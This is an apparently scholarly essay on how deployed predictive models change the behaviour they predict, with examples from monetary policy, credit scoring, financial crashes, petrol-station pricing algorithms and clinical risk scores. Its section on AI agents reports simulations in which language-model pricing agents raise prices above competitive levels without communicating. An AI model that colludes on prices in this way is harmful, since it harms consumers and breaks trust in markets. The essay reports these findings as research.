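Lucas thought that if a government announces a rule and people understand it, economists can try to work out how behaviour depends on the rule. This dependence is a kind of distribution map, with the parameters of a policy in place of those of a predictive model. Economists have since tried to estimate parts of this map from several past policy shocks. Lucas saw no hope of predicting the response to a series of improvised, unexplained decisions, because that response depends on what people guess the rule to be. He concluded that policymakers must take citizens into their confidence if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. An operator who keeps an AI system's policy secret may prevent some people from exploiting it, but also makes people's response harder to predict.

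### How much does the critique matter in practice?

The critique's logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. An old model may remain accurate enough if people barely look ahead or the policy barely changes.

For a long time, the evidence seemed to favour the old models. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) compiled all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique in them. Researchers usually looked for such evidence by testing for super-exogeneity, which means that a relationship, such as the demand for money, stays the same when the process behind its inputs changes. Ericsson and Irons used UK money demand to show how such a test can refute the critique, and reported that numerous studies had refuted it for other relationships.

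Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, gave a reason to distrust these results. He simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. A null result from the test on real data is therefore only weak evidence that the critique is unimportant in practice.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's simulated economy was of a type that reproduces observed business cycles poorly. He ran a similar experiment with a model estimated from US data, in which people look ahead to varying degrees. After 120 quarters, the central bank switches from one interest-rate rule to another. He took these rules from studies of how the Federal Reserve behaved before and after about 1980. He generated 5,000 artificial histories for each combination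 and fitted to them the kind of backward-looking model that Lucas had warned against.

He then applied a Chow test, which checks whether fitting the two periods separately describes the data better than a single fit by more than chance would explain. The test detected a change in 6% of histories in the median forward-looking economy, and in at most 15.8% in any of them. If the policy had stayed the same, it would have falsely detected a change in about 5% of histories.

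Rudebusch conceded that the test might be weak, so he also compared the fitted coefficients. A common measure of inflation's persistence varied by only 0.04 to 0.18 between policy rules, depending on how far people looked ahead. This comparison is better evidence than the test result because it doesn't depend on the test's power. It suggests that an economist who kept using the old model after a policy change of historical size would have made modest errors. However, the result was sensitive to how strongly spending responds to interest rates.

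It may also depend on an adjustment that Rudebusch made. One estimated rule for the years before 1980 raises the interest rate by only 0.81 points for each point of inflation. With a response this weak, the real cost of borrowing falls as inflation rises, so expecting higher inflation can cause it. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he increased the figure to 1.1. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, instead simulated a switch from a weak response of 0.4 to a strong one of 1.5. The switch reduced the standard deviation of inflation by two thirds and made the random errors of the fitted model much smaller.

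The standard Chow test assumes that these errors are equally large before and after the policy change. Lubik and Surico therefore compared it with a version that corrects for the difference. The table shows how often each version detected the change, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

| Response to inflation | Quarters before and after | Equation | Standard test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
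| 0.4, then 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 0.4, then 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4, then 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Output | 3% | 12% |
| 0.4, then 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| 1.5, then 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 6% | 16% |
| 1.5, then 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

For output, the standard test detected the first change less often than it would have raised a false alarm if nothing had changed. Even the corrected test missed the change in the inflation equation more than half the time, although there were almost 36 years of data and the policy change had made inflation far less volatile.

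Lubik and Surico also applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. They found instability in the equations for output and inflation with the corrected test but not with the standard one. The change of policy may not have caused this instability, because some economists attribute the calmer economy after the early 1980s to smaller shocks. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, smaller shocks could reproduce the lower volatility but not the fall in inflation's persistence, which is some evidence for the policy explanation.

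I think the early failures to find instability are therefore very weak evidence about how strongly people respond to policy. Rudebusch's small coefficient changes are stronger evidence, but only about changes between rules that both keep the economy stable. The same caution applies to a world model that passes a stability test after an AI system starts work. The city may collect 8,760 hourly prices in a year, but if its buying rule has changed only once, it has only one comparison between two rules.

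### Changing one's features to get a better decision

Computer scientists study a simpler version of the problem, called strategic classification, in which individuals respond to a rule that classifies them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes the usual order of moves. The decision-maker first announces a rule. Each person then weighs the value of a better decision against the burden of changing the features the rule uses, and makes the change with the largest net benefit. The decision-maker sees only the changed features.

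Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 600, because past borrowers above this level repaid reliably. A loan is worth £500 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their scores for £10 a point without becoming any more able to repay. They will pay for up to 50 points, so those with scores between 550 and 599 move to 600. The old records were correct about people with a score of 600, but many of the people who now have this score are worse risks.

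If the bank anticipates this, it can raise the threshold to 650. Only applicants who started with at least 600 will find it worth reaching, so the bank lends to exactly the people it originally wanted. But those who started between 600 and 649 must now pay up to £500 to get a loan that they would have got without paying anything if nobody had manipulated their score. The higher threshold also works only if everyone faces the same cost per point. An applicant who pays £20 per point can afford only 25 points, so the bank will turn away reliable borrowers who face this higher cost and started between 600 and 624.

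Podimata emphasises that not all adaptation is manipulation. A student who studies harder to reach a university's admission threshold becomes a better candidate, while one who changes schools only to get a higher class rank may not. Researchers distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Past data on class rank and later results can look the same whether or not class rank causes those results, so modellers need other evidence about which features are causal before they can use a world model to predict the effects of a new admission rule.

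Podimata cites studies from economics, computer science and public policy that document people adapting in these ways. Most of the theory assumes that people know the decision rule completely, which she considers far from the truth. Several researchers have modelled people with partial knowledge of the rule, but no standard model has emerged.

### A simulation of credit scoring

Perdomo and colleagues used strategic classification to test their theory of retraining. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, in which about 45% of the people had defaulted. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicted default from ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, and how many open credit lines and real estate loans they had.

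Each applicant wants a low predicted risk, but pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. If x is the applicant's original features, x′ the changed ones and θ the model's weights on them, the applicant chooses x′ to maximise

−θ · x′ − ‖x′ − x‖² / (2ε)

The best choice is x′ = x − εθ, so the constant ε, which sets how easily people can change their features, is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. Defaults stay as they were in the original data, so all of the adaptation is manipulation.

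The simulated bank then repeatedly retrained its model on the changed features. The model settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and never settled for large ones. The retraining theorem's limit on ε is at most 0.027 in this simulation, and of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tested, only 0.01 was below it. They also tried a method that adjusts the model by one small step per round. The model again settled for small values of ε, although none of these values met the condition that guarantees this. Retraining can therefore succeed even when the theorems' conditions are not met.

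The assumed response is quite mild, since every applicant moves by the same amount in the same direction. The deployed model still ranks applicants in the same order but underestimates everyone's risk. For example, if the squares of the three weights add up to 0.25 and ε is 4, an applicant the model would have given a 50% risk of default now gets 27%. Real applicants differ in what they know and what they can afford, which would change the order too, so the simulation is evidence about retraining but not about how borrowers behave.

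### Drivers and pedestrians around autonomous vehicles

Other road users can also learn a rule. When a car brakes to let another driver cut in, that driver learns little, because many human drivers would do the same. But if all cars of a recognisable type always brake, other drivers can rely on it and cut in more often, and pedestrians can step into the road with more confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of such a change, citing a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, but they don't estimate how large it would be.

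In a survey, people say how they would treat a driverless car, but they may never have encountered one, and they risk no collision by giving an aggressive answer. Observations on the road record what people actually do, but in the first months this may mostly be a reaction to something new. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned about drivers who have become used to the cars. More convincing evidence would come from comparing how people behave towards autonomous and ordinary cars at the same junctions, and repeating the comparison over several years.

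How much such a change would matter also depends on what the safety record counts. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For a clean record of that length, the usual 95% upper limit is about three failures per million miles. Suppose that other drivers cut in once every 1,000 miles during the test, and that failures can happen only at those moments. The car has then handled 1,000 cut-ins, which gives an upper limit of about three failures per 1,000 cut-ins.

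If drivers later cut in five times as often, this limit allows 15 failures per million miles instead of three. The engineers can then no longer rely on the record per mile, but they can still use the record per cut-in as long as drivers cut in the same way as before. If drivers also start leaving smaller gaps, neither record applies.

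## When many market participants act on similar models

Suppose the city's engineers have learned from a trial how the electricity market responds to their buyer. Their world model correctly predicts that moving 300 megawatts to 3 a.m. will raise the price from £40 to £55, which is still cheaper than buying at any other hour. Then two other cities of the same size install the same software, and the three systems together move 900 megawatts to 3 a.m. If the price still rises by £0.05 per megawatt, it reaches £85. Each city's model was right about the effect of its own purchases, but the trial took place in a market with only one such buyer.

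Much of the evidence on this problem comes from finance, where large numbers of traders have relied on similar models for decades.

### How a risk model can create the risk it leaves out

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term "endogenous risk" for the danger from shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself, as opposed to shocks that reach it from outside. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each pedestrian pushes slightly sideways with every step, and the engineers had apparently assumed that the pushes of people walking at random would cancel out. But whenever the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further. In later tests the bridge barely moved with up to 156 people on it, but ten more made the wobble much worse, so a trial with 100 people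 would have found almost nothing wrong.

Value-at-risk models can similarly lead banks and funds to make the same trades at the same time. These models use recent price movements to estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the bank or fund has to sell.

Suppose 100 funds each hold £100 million of the same shares. Each fund's model estimates a 5% loss on a bad day, and its rules cap that estimated loss at £5 million. Every 1% fall in the price adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, and every £400 million of sales lowers the price by 1%.

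Bad news now lowers the price by 2%. Each fund's shares are worth £98 million, and the estimated bad-day loss rises to 5.5%. With that estimate, a fund may hold only £90.9 million, so it sells £7.1 million. Together the funds sell £709 million, which lowers the price by another 1.8% and raises the estimate again.

| Round | Fall in price | Estimated bad-day loss | Sales per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
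| Bad news | 2.0% | 5.5% | £7.1m |
| 1 | 1.8% | 5.9% | £5.2m |
| 2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | £3.2m |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.5% | £1.9m |
| 4 | 0.5% | 6.6% | £1.0m |

By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by 6.7%. The total fall would have been 2.0% if only one fund had used the model, 2.2% with ten funds, and almost 18% with 200. Price records from the years when ten funds used the model would therefore give little indication of how far the price could fall when 200 do.

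Danielsson and Shin compare using a standard risk model to studying past spins of a roulette wheel. Studying past spins works because bets don't affect the wheel, but a market in which traders react to each other is more like poker. Danielsson and Shin accept that treating a market like roulette does little harm when the market is calm or traders hold diverse positions. But it fails in a crisis, when a risk model matters most.

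Safety rules for individual firms can have the same effect. British regulators required life insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices, but suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers close to failing the test would have had to sell shares, making such a fall more likely. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) compared simulated markets with and without widespread use of value-at-risk limits. The limits, which each firm adopts to reduce its own risk, led to lower prices, deeper and longer slumps, and more volatility.

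### The crash of 1987 and the quantitative funds in 2007

Before the crash of October 1987, investors with about $100 billion used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the US market fell by about 10%. By Danielsson and Shin's figures, the insurers should then have sold about $12 billion of shares under the rule, but had managed to sell only $4 billion. The remaining orders were waiting when the market opened on Monday 19 October. Sellers so outnumbered buyers that much of the stock market stopped functioning. The rule relied on funds being able to sell near the current price, which was realistic for one fund but not for all of them at once.

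An official inquiry, the Brady Commission, attributed the size and speed of the crash to portfolio insurance and similar practices. The insured funds were only about 3% of the market, but Danielsson and Shin say that many other investors followed informal versions of the same rule, such as standing orders to sell below a certain price.

Users of similar models may not know how similar their models are. In August 2007, many hedge funds used statistical models to buy shares that they expected to do well and bet against shares that they expected to do badly, so movements of the whole market should have largely cancelled out. Yet on 7 and 8 August these funds lost heavily while the market hardly moved, and the press soon reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs described 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row, although under a normal distribution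 not even one would be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. This moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then cut their own positions and caused further losses. Prices partly recovered on 10 August, which fits forced selling better than a lasting failure of the models. Each fund had spread its money over hundreds of shares, but this gave little protection when other funds held the same ones.

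Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners. It lost heavily in the same week of 2007 but showed no stress in the financial turmoil of August 1998, when far less money was invested in such strategies. Khandani and Lo (2010) later found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had suddenly withdrawn on 8 August 2007.

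### An option formula that came true and then stopped being true

Acting on similar models can also bring prices closer to what the models predict. One example is the Black–Scholes formula of 1973 for pricing options, which MacKenzie and Millo studied. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, up to a certain date.

Volatility, meaning how much the share price will fluctuate, is the only input to the formula that traders cannot observe directly. Traders can therefore work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price.

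MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and its Worlds* that the formula fitted prices only roughly at first. Black and Scholes found systematic errors in New York prices, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found larger ones on the new Chicago options exchange. By the late 1970s, the errors in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

Traders helped remove these errors by acting on the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find pairs of options on the same share in which one was overpriced relative to the other. They sold the overpriced option and bought the cheaper one, which moved both prices towards the formula's values. Trading conditions also came closer to the formula's assumptions. For example, it assumes that traders can buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which US rules prohibited. Regulators later allowed options dealers to do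 so if their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge the theory prescribes.

After the 1987 crash, the fit worsened again. The formula assumes that share prices move in small random steps, and on that assumption the fall in share-index futures on 19 October had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, the prices of options that pay out in a crash have usually implied a higher volatility than the prices of other options.

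MacKenzie and Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the formula succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it, not because it discovered an existing pattern in prices. A rival explanation is that the formula was always correct and traders gradually learned this. MacKenzie replies that prices would then not have moved away from the formula again after 1987. This rules out a formula that is always correct, but not one that is nearly correct until traders start to fear a crash. Cheaper trading would also have brought prices closer to the formula even if nobody had bought Black's sheets, and MacKenzie accepts that technology contributed to this.

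The later failure also has competing explanations. Traders may have learned that crashes happen. MacKenzie cites evidence that prices changed too much for this to be the whole explanation. He suggests that the change partly reflects a collective defence by traders after the crash almost bankrupted a chain of options dealers.

Using the theory may even have contributed to its failure, since portfolio insurers relied on the same mathematics to decide how much to sell. If their sales deepened the crash, they helped cause an event that was practically impossible according to the formula. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases like this, in which using a model produces results that contradict it.

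This does not mean that traders can make any formula come true. MacKenzie himself calls that a "crude claim", as Healy (2006) notes. Traders who relied on an arbitrary formula would probably have lost money and stopped using it.

### What happens to a pattern after publication

When investors act on a published pattern in share returns, they tend to weaken it. If a study finds that a certain kind of share earns high returns, investors who read it buy those shares, which raises their prices and lowers their later returns.

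McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how returns changed after publication for 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest expected returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The average monthly return was 0.582% in the period the original study covered, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication.

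A predictor's returns could decline because the original researchers tried many patterns and reported one that worked by chance, or because investors acted on the study. A chance pattern should fail as soon as the original data end, whereas most investors can react only once they hear of the study. McLean and Pontiff could separate the two explanations because publication came, on average, 56 months after the data ended. They estimated that returns were 26% lower than in the original data during that gap, and 58% lower after publication. They attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to publication. This may be too low, because some investors read drafts and so caused part of the earlier decline.

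Other changes after publication support this reading. Trading in the relevant shares increased, and returns were lower for predictors that investors could exploit cheaply. Once a predictor was published, its returns also moved more closely with those of other published predictors. This suggests that the same investors were using many of them, the kind of overlap that Khandani and Lo suspected was behind the losses of 2007.

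However, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, found a similar decline without publication. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for those that predicted returns in the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. Much of the decline may therefore come from chance and changes in the whole market, such as the spread of the internet. But the comparison is imperfect because many of the mined ratios concern company investment, share issues and other themes that academics also wrote about, so investors who acted on the published research could have reduced the returns these ratios predicted as well.

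The 32-point estimate is therefore uncertain, but the practical problem for validation remains. A fund that tested these predictors on fresh data just before publication would have expected to earn about 0.40% a month but then earned 0.26%.

### Petrol stations with pricing algorithms

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, so a test with one user would have missed the main effect.

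For the 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues had the prices of every German station from 2016 to 2018 but no list of those using the software. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two features of its pricing, such as the number of daily changes and the speed of its response to rivals, changed abruptly within four weeks. Because adopters might also have differed in other ways, such as having better managers, the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since head offices could help their stations install it.

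Margins didn't change significantly at stations without a local competitor. In two-station markets, margins didn't change when one station adopted a pricing algorithm but rose by about 38% when both did. The increase began only about a year after the second station adopted. By then, each station was more likely to match its rival's price cuts immediately, so a cut would win few extra customers. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms had learned not to compete.

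Another possibility is that both stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say in a separate article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), that they could not observe which software a station used and know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. This uncertainty about the cause of the higher margins does not cast doubt on the difference between one station adopting and both adopting. The accepted version of the study used a revised method to identify adopters and again found that margins rose by almost 40% where all stations had adopted.

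If a regulator had tested the software at only one station in each two-station market, it would have found no effect on margins, however many stations took part. A trial at both stations would also have found no effect if it had ended after six months.

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes a single developer, whose model alone determines the distribution of the data. In the petrol market, the data also depend on what the competitor uses. A model's context of use should therefore specify how many others may act on similar models. A trial too small to move the market cannot show what happens when those others do so.

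### AI agents that trade and set prices

Large language models could lead more market participants to act on similar models, because many firms would build their agents on the same few LLMs. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes simultaneous selling and flash crashes among such agents as "mechanistically plausible".

The survey presents these as risks and not as observed events, and most of the evidence on how the agents interact comes from simulations.

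Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, simulated markets in which language models set prices without communicating. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and short-sighted agents had instructions to focus on immediate profit. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

| Simulated sellers | Price above competitive level |
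|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |

The effect of adding users changes direction here, so a test with two or three agents would be a poor guide to a market with five. Differences between the agents usually lowered prices, but prices were still 21% above the competitive level when a larger model was paired with a smaller one.

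People may also refuse to leave pricing to an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many used it at first, but they often overrode it or undercut its prices, and its use declined. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion.

For trading, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. These remaining trades were more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. If N agents have remaining trades with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the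 variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 remains however many agents join. Ten agents would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and a thousand more would hardly reduce it further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even stronger overlap in a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

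Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market. With accurate information, the price followed the stock's true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. But when every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, more AI trading made the price less accurate. With only AI agents trading, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. The size of this effect may differ in real markets, because the simulation included no informed human traders who could profit by trading against the shared mistake.

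Real markets have so far provided little evidence about such agents. Keppo and colleagues consider firms' use of language models for pricing too recent for large-scale public data. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders don't expect autonomous AI traders soon. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports a deputy governor's warning that agents reacting in unison could amplify price swings. Researchers are building simulators with AI agents as market participants, but the best evidence from a real market is still the petrol study, in which stations adopted their software years before language models could set prices.

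## When decisions change the outcomes used to check the model

Once a model is in use, its developers can compare its predictions with new records instead of old ones, whose main weakness is that they describe a world without the AI system. But the new records show what happened after people or machines acted on the predictions, and this can make a useful model look wrong or a harmful one look right.

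Suppose the city's world model predicts a power shortage on Thursday evening. The AI system charges every battery in advance, and no shortage occurs. An engineer who compares the forecast with the outcome will record a false alarm, even if charging the batteries prevented a blackout. Much of the research on this problem comes from medicine, where doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat.

### Prevented harm counts as a false alarm

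A hospital has 1,000 patients and a model that gives 100 of them a 40% risk of deteriorating and the other 900 a 5% risk. In the old records, when nobody received preventive treatment, 40 patients in the high-risk group and 45 in the low-risk group deteriorated, exactly as the model forecast. The hospital now treats the high-risk group, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the cases, so only 10 of the 100 deteriorate.

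Medical researchers often score such a model by its AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The hospital's model scored 0.70 on the old records but only 0.54 on the new ones, so it now looks almost useless, even though it helped prevent 30 of 85 deteriorations.

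Developers often refit a model to recent data when its accuracy drops. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines the effect of doing this without accounting for treatment. In the hospital, the refitted model would give the high-risk group a 10% risk. If doctors treat only patients above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 40 of the 100 deteriorate again. The next refit restores the 40% forecast, and the cycle repeats. Liley and colleagues compare this to a health service that vaccinates widely against flu, sees few cases, and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine.

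Refitting can also hide the cause of a risk. Suppose a score shows that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely, so doctors take patients off it in January. If developers then refit the score using that year's admissions and the drugs patients were taking at the start of January, the drug will look safer than it is.

Doctors may also adjust treatment gradually, doing more for patients with higher scores. Here, Liley and colleagues prove that each type of patient has exactly one score that matches their actual risk after doctors act on it. Refitting the model doesn't always reach that score. The refitted scores end up alternating between two values if, near that score, a one-point increase in predicted risk leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk by one percentage point or more.

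With a weaker response, the scores can converge, but not necessarily to the value that is best for patients. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and each point of predicted risk leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk by 0.75 points. The first score of 40% brings the risk down to 10%. Successive refits then give scores of 10%, 32.5%, 15.6%, 28.3% and so on, converging to 22.9%. At that value, the score is performatively stable and equals the patient's actual risk, but that risk is more than twice the 10% in the first year of treatment.

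Better modelling methods don't solve the problem. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude model that divides patients into two risk groups and a better one that gives each patient an individual risk. Without treatment, the crude model's predictions were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points and the better model's by 5.6. But when doctors acted on the crude model and developers fitted the better one to the results, the better model's average error was 19.7 points. The treatment had lowered the risk of patients just above the crude model's dividing line and raised it for those just below, which created a jump that the better model's smooth formula could not fit. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 would keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both kinds of model to the same year's data before comparing them.

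They also call a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) potentially seriously flawed. The proposal would let developers update medical models as long as they monitor performance. Monitoring can detect a drop in accuracy, but the drop looks much the same whether the patients have changed or the treatment has worked.

### Harm can improve the score

Doctors sometimes reserve a treatment for patients they expect to do well, because it is scarce or has severe side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can then harm patients and score better because of that harm. Its example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiation.

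Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. After six months, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but without it only 20% of the second group would survive that long. A model fitted to the clinic's records correctly predicts 60% and 40%. The clinic now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%, to spare the others the side effects.

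| Six-month results | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deaths in total | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The clinic treats exactly the patients who don't benefit, and 20 more people die. The model's AUC rises because their deaths widen the gap between the two groups.

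van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that there are two groups of patients, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do badly | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
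| Patients expected to do badly | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The hospital that prevented 30 deteriorations belongs in the first row and the cancer clinic in the last. A rising AUC is a bad sign in both cases, but the AUC alone does not show this.

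The clinic is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't report a measured case of this harm. But they note that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In their simulations, some models were harmful even though their AUC rose. This happened at ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

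Another common check is calibration, which tests whether 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% actually survive. In the cancer clinic only 20% do, so this check would reveal a problem. But the hospital's model would also fail, because it predicted that 40% of a group would deteriorate and only 10% did. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it did not change outcomes, either because each group's treatment stayed the same or because it changed only where treatment has no effect. A regulator who insists that a model stay calibrated would therefore reject every model that improves outcomes.

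The direction of the error is more informative. Fewer cancer patients survived than predicted, which suggests harm, and fewer hospital patients deteriorated than predicted, which suggests benefit. But these comparisons use outcomes from different years, and a new drug or a change in referrals could produce the same differences.

Refitting the model removes even this clue. A model fitted to the clinic's new records predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, so the clinic continues to withhold treatment and 20% survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, and developers who see only the new records have no sign that treatment would save lives. The guidance from US and European medicines regulators that van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed called for monitoring models after deployment, but mostly for their predictive performance.

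### Good control hides the effect it relies on

A system that counteracts every threat can make its own actions look pointless. For example, if an unheated room would be as cold as the air outside, a thermostat can keep it at 20 degrees by adding 20, 15 and 10 degrees of warmth on days when it is 0, 5 and 10 degrees outside. Because the room is always at 20, plotting its temperature against either heating or outdoor temperature will show no relationship.

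Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that raises its output while the controlled variable is below a target and lowers it while the variable is above. If the output is a room's heating, the controlled variable its temperature and the outside disturbance the weather, then the correlation between heating and temperature was 0.002, although heating directly affects temperature. The correlation between heating and weather was −0.999, although weather affects heating only through temperature. Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help, because good control, not a small sample, causes the near-zero correlation.

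An analyst who measured the weather perfectly could still recover the relationship by adding the weather's effect to the heating's effect, since the sum always equals the room temperature. But when Kennaway left about a tenth of the variance in the disturbance unmeasured, the correlation between this sum and the temperature fell from 1 to 0.13.

The city's AI system could also produce such records. If it adds reserves whenever supply looks tight, shortages may be as rare on tight days as on easy ones. A world model refitted to these records might predict that tight supply doesn't make shortages more likely. The verifier could then correctly prove that a policy with smaller reserves meets the specification in the modelled market, but the real city would run short of power on the first tight day if it adopted that policy.

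Economists face the same difficulty when they judge a central bank's warning signs. In the late 1980s, officials at the US Federal Reserve suggested using commodity prices as an early indicator of inflation, and economists tested the idea by checking how well these prices had forecast inflation in the past. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, objected that an indicator may forecast poorly because the bank already responds to it well. His simplest model is

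inflation = s + u + noise

where s is the indicator and u is the effect of the bank's policy. The bank minimises the variation in inflation by setting u = −s. Inflation then consists only of noise, and a regression of inflation on the indicator gives a coefficient of zero. An economist who advised the bank to ignore the indicator would bring back all the variation that the policy had removed. If the bank offsets only 80% of the threat, the coefficient is 0.2. It measures what the policy leaves over, and not what would happen without the policy.

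Woodford also argues that an indicator's record of good forecasts is a poor reason to start responding to it. Suppose the bank cannot observe s, but a private forecaster can, and the bank sets u to −1 times the published forecast. The forecaster knows this and predicts only the inflation that will remain, which is s/2. To offset the whole threat, the bank would have to set u to −2 times the forecast. But the forecaster would then lower the forecast to s/3, and the bank would need −3 times the forecast. The forecasts are as accurate as possible throughout, but no response by the bank is optimal given how the forecaster behaves.

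Control engineers have studied the loss of information under feedback for decades. They call a system identifiable if data can determine its parameters. In a simple example, let the room's deviation from its target temperature follow

next deviation = a × current deviation + b × heating + noise

where heating also means the deviation from its usual level. If the thermostat always sets heating = f × current deviation, then

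next deviation = (a + bf) × current deviation + noise

The data then determine only the sum a + bf, as Pelckmans (2010) shows in lecture slides for a similar example. If a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and f = −0.8, the sum is 0.5. A room with a = 0.5 and b = 0 would produce the same data, even though heating has no effect in that room.

Changing the thermostat's setting to f = −0.4 raises the sum to 0.7, which gives a second equation, and the two equations determine both a and b. If the heating did nothing, the sum would have stayed at 0.5. Engineers can also determine a and b by adding to the heating an outside signal that doesn't depend on the temperature.

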